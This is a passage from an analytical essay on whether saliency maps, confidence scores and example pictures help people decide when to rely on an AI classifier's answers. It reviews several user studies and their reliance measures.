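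Other researchers classify the same cases differently. Raees and Papangelis show that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Some schemes also count it as appropriate reliance when a person finds the right answer after her first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, but RAIR and RSR exclude such cases. Comparing the underlying counts is therefore safer than comparing the labels.

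Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The explanations worked much like saliency maps, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI. Each person judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct answer. The AI was wrong on half of these reviews, though its overall accuracy was 86%.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
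|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

They conclude that the highlights did more than make people agree with the AI more often, since RAIR rose (p = 0.05) and RSR didn't fall significantly, meaning people accepted more good advice without accepting much more bad advice. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The share of people switching to the AI's answer rose by about 9 percentage points when the AI was right and by 2 when it was wrong. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between these increases has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so equal increases would also fit the data.

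People without highlights mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They switched in 28% of the cases where they should have kept their answer and in 30% of the cases where they should have switched. Their RSR of 72% therefore doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)* reports a similar difficulty with written explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

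### Maps next to the AI's answer

The most informative experiment with pictures comes from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 people pictures, each with the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence in that label, and asked them to decide whether the label was correct. Half of the people worked with the everyday categories of ImageNet and half with 120 dog breeds, so the experiment covers tasks like the barn and tasks like the terriers.

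Some people saw only the confidence score. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, or three training pictures of the predicted category that were most similar by the network's measure. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. This map contained no information about the network, so it can serve as a sham map.

The table gives the share of correct decisions on ordinary photographs, where the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

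| | ImageNet, AI right | ImageNet, AI wrong | Dogs, AI right | Dogs, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 86% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Object map (sham) | 84% | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| Three similar pictures | 89% | 63% | 80% | 33% |

On ImageNet, people did best with the similar pictures, which were the only addition that improved decisions about both right and wrong labels. Someone who sees three lorikeets next to a bird labelled "lorikeet" can notice that the bird's colours are different. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw similar pictures got 77% right and the five who saw Grad-CAM got 68%, but these groups are tiny.

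With dogs, the similar pictures and the Extremal Perturbation maps made people about 4 points better at accepting correct labels and 9 points worse at rejecting wrong ones. If a network confuses two breeds that look alike, pictures of the wrong breed will resemble the dog too. The maps and the similar pictures also tended to make people accept the network's mistakes on dog pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to fool it.

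An AI in ordinary use is right more often than this one was, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match how often the network is right, and how confident it is, on the full datasets. I filled in the figures marked "about" from their published rates.

| Estimated accuracy at normal frequencies | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every label above a fixed confidence | 80.8% | 81.1% |
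| Person with confidence score only | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| Person with object map (sham) | about 87% | about 75% |
| Person with Grad-CAM | 88.8% | about 80% |
| Person with similar pictures | about 88% | 82.9% |

Grad-CAM showed a gain of 4 points over the confidence score on ImageNet, but nearly all of this gain came from pictures that the network had labelled correctly and with high confidence. People's acceptance of those labels rose from 92% to 98%, and simply agreeing more often would have had the same effect. The sham map, which contained no information about the network, produced about half the gain. Each of these rates is based on roughly 100 answers, so small differences between the methods mean little.

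Kim, Meister and colleagues also found that people accepted AI predictions too readily. In one task in *HIVE* (2021), designed to measure confirmation bias, people saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. The explanations led them to accept wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This objection applies less to the study's other task, in which people chose among four labels and the maps also failed to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

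The same seems to be true of medical images. Müller reports that in work by Sayres and colleagues on eye disease, saliency maps helped with some images and did harm with others.

### Why maps can raise both doubt and agreement

Maps made people more likely to expect an error when they had to predict the AI, but mostly made them more likely to accept the AI's answer when they saw it. Different error rates can't explain this contrast, because the AI was wrong on about two thirds of the pictures in both of Yang and colleagues' experiments and, counting the altered pictures, in Nguyen and colleagues' too.

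I think much of the conflict comes from how the experiments score a change of mind. Suppose the AI answers "flagpole" and a saliency map makes that answer seem more plausible.

| Task | Without the map | With the map | What the change looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | "It will say barn" | "It will say flagpole" | Doubt about the AI |
| Judge the answer "flagpole" | "That's wrong" | "That's right" | Agreement with the AI |

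In both tasks, the person has moved towards the AI's answer. Under the formal model from 2022, we would expect this whenever the saliency map for "flagpole" looks like what people would mark to justify that answer.

The two changes are very different for the person, though. If she is predicting the AI's answer, she can say "flagpole" and still believe she is looking at a barn. If she is judging the label, she has changed her mind about the picture. Few people would change their minds about a barn, but many might about a terrier, where they have no firm view. So the same map could help her tell her judgement from the AI's in a prediction task but lead her to adopt the AI's judgement in an advice task.

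This doesn't explain why maps in the 2021 study also moved people away from the AI's answer when it was right, while Grad-CAM in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment made people accept correct labels more often. The difference may be whether people see the AI's answer. An odd map leaves someone who is predicting the answer unsure what the AI said, but someone who sees the label "barn" under a picture of a barn has little reason to reject it.

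Whether people accept an AI's label also depends on what the map marks. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted a dog's whole face, which people found convincing even when the breed was wrong. The sham map sometimes marked the entire body or something irrelevant, and people who saw it rejected more labels, both right and wrong. On the dogs, they accepted 63% of labels, compared with 67% for people with only a confidence score and 73% for those with Extremal Perturbation. The sham map's failure to raise acceptance suggests that people don't take just any explanation as a sign of competence.

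It also fits the idea that people compare a map with what they would have marked themselves, since most people would look at the face to identify a dog. Maps may have looked strange more often in the 2022 experiment, which used adversarial pictures.

Effort could also play a part, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, though less so here, because Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to decide whether the AI was right, which gave them some reason to study the map. In a text task, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust an AI may be more inclined to read its explanations.

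Researchers could fairly easily find out which of these reasons matters most. Using one set of pictures and maps, they could first record each person's own label, then ask some people to predict the AI's answer and others to judge an answer they can see. If the scoring explains the conflict, maps should move both groups towards the AI's answer on the same pictures.

### Knowing how good one is oneself

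To decide whether to rely on an AI that disagrees with her, a person has to know how likely she is to be right, as well as understand the AI. A saliency map contains no information about her own accuracy, so even if it gave her a perfect understanding of the AI, that wouldn't be enough.

Suppose there are two labels, she is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is her is

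$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.8$, this is 0.14/0.38, or 37%, so she should follow the AI. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time, she gets 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and wrongly keeps her own answer, even though she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. For the same reason, she will delegate too few pictures to the AI.

People seem to be poor judges of their own performance. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse. They also cite Lai and Tan, who found that people couldn't estimate their performance accurately. The chatbot users who answered logic questions with the AI's help also overestimated their scores.

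In a study using pictures, Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each trial whether they knew the category. With only a confidence score to help them, people got 61.9% of decisions right for dog breeds they said they knew and 61.6% for breeds they didn't. On ImageNet, the difference was about 3 percentage points. Everyone had just read a definition and seen three sample pictures, which may have helped those who were new to a breed. Even so, people in this study would have been wrong to trust their own judgement more because they knew the breed.

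A person who overrates herself may already keep her own answer too often. If a saliency map reduces projection by showing her that the AI bases its answers on strange grounds, she may keep her own even more often. The same lesson could be useful to a person who underrates herself.

### Other ways to improve reliance

A confidence score is easier to produce than a map and is at least meant to indicate whether the answer is right. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people with only the score did worse on dog images than a rule that accepted every label above 50% confidence. The score also misleads people when the AI is confidently wrong. People with only the score rejected only 43% of these wrong labels on ImageNet and 26% on dog images. Every participant saw the score, so the experiment can't show how much the score helped.

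Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues report that Green and Chen's participants performed best this way. Answering first also makes it obvious when the person and the AI disagree, which is part of what a saliency map is supposed to do. But people may defend an answer once they have given it. Schemmer and colleagues' participants all answered first, and those without highlights followed correct advice in only 30% of the cases where they needed it. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear whether answering first was the cause.

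Showing similar pictures is another option, but it seems to work only when the person can see how they differ from the picture in front of her. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off as with the dogs. Explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than those that highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Both effects are very uncertain in size, with intervals from about 1% to 25% or more.

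The most direct remedy is to teach people where the AI fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that a person decides whether to rely on the AI by recalling similar cases. If a new case is close enough to one she has learned from, she applies that lesson. Otherwise she falls back on her earlier habit, such as deferring to the AI whenever she is unsure.

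A program uses this model to choose the lessons. It goes through possible teaching cases and picks the one that would most reduce the errors of the person and AI together, then the next, and so on. Each lesson has four parts:

1. She answers the case herself.
2. She sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. She sees a description of similar cases, with two contrasting examples that mark where the lesson stops applying.
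4. She writes down a rule for when to rely on the AI.

With the barn, she might see that the AI answered "flagpole", compare other barns with and without weathervanes, and write "don't trust it on buildings with something thin on the roof". She could then apply this rule to photographs the AI hasn't labelled yet, so the rule is useful for delegation too. Unlike a saliency map, the lesson also takes her own ability into account, because the program recommends relying on the AI only where it is expected to do better than she does.

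Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with online workers who answered questions about passages of text. About half of those who took the lessons correctly identified where the AI failed, and their performance improved. However, the researchers had simulated the AI so that its errors fell into recognisable groups, after finding that a real model had only a few small regions of error. If an AI's mistakes are scattered, there may be no rule to learn. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that if nobody can tell when random errors occur, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

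A map might still be useful in such a lesson, to suggest what the failures have in common. That would be closer to how developers use maps when they look for faults.

### How much a map could add

Before testing a map on people, researchers can estimate how much room for improvement there is. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this by comparing people with an ideal user, who knows how often each pattern in the pictures goes with each label and always makes the best decision.

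They prove that an explanation has no value for this ideal user. A program computes the map from the picture and the AI's answer, so the map contains no information about the right label beyond what is already in those two. The AI's answer is redundant too if the user sees everything the AI saw. People miss things they could see in the picture, so a map can still help them, but only by getting them to make better use of the picture.

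Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- The theoretic value is how much better the ideal user does with the picture than by always making the choice that is best on average.
- The human-complementary value is how much the ideal user could still gain from the picture beyond what people's own decisions already contain.
- The behavioural value is how much better people actually do with the explanation than without it.

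The following invented figures show why the human-complementary value matters. For simplicity, a person's accuracy here measures what she has already learned from the picture.

| | Barn or flagpole | Silky or Yorkshire terrier |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the same label | 50% | 50% |
| Person without a map | 97% | 65% |
| Ideal user | 99% | 95% |
| Room for improvement | 2 points | 30 points |

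A map can show most clearly with the barn that the AI judges on other grounds, but she can gain almost no accuracy there because she only has to keep her own answer. She could gain a lot with the terriers, but a map centred on the ears helps only if she can find out what the ears should look like.

Guo and colleagues worked through an example of deciding whether to take a biopsy, using chest X-rays and other patient data. The ideal user gained about 25% over the best fixed policy, so explanations could in principle help. But LIME and a similar method called SHAP provided little of this gain on their own, and less than example cases did. Almost all of it came from the X-rays and other patient data. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the example doesn't show how doctors would respond to a saliency map.

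Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, showing similar examples raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Because the intervals overlap, much of the benefit may have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as reading more carefully. In the other experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the explanations containing little information that people hadn't already used.

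Researchers disagree about what a useful explanation has to do. Fok and Weld argue that it must let people verify the AI's answer, and Müller notes that critics fault saliency maps for not doing this. Guo and colleagues reply that this requirement is too strict, since information can improve decisions without revealing the right answer. For example, someone who learns that an AI is generally unreliable can make better use of her own knowledge.

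I find this reply convincing, but it leaves maps with a fairly narrow role. They should help most when a person hasn't looked at the right part of the picture but could judge it correctly if she did. A doctor who has overlooked a faint line on an X-ray may recognise a fracture as soon as a map draws her attention to it. She would then have a good reason to follow the AI, although that reason would come from her own judgement of the picture, which the map has changed.
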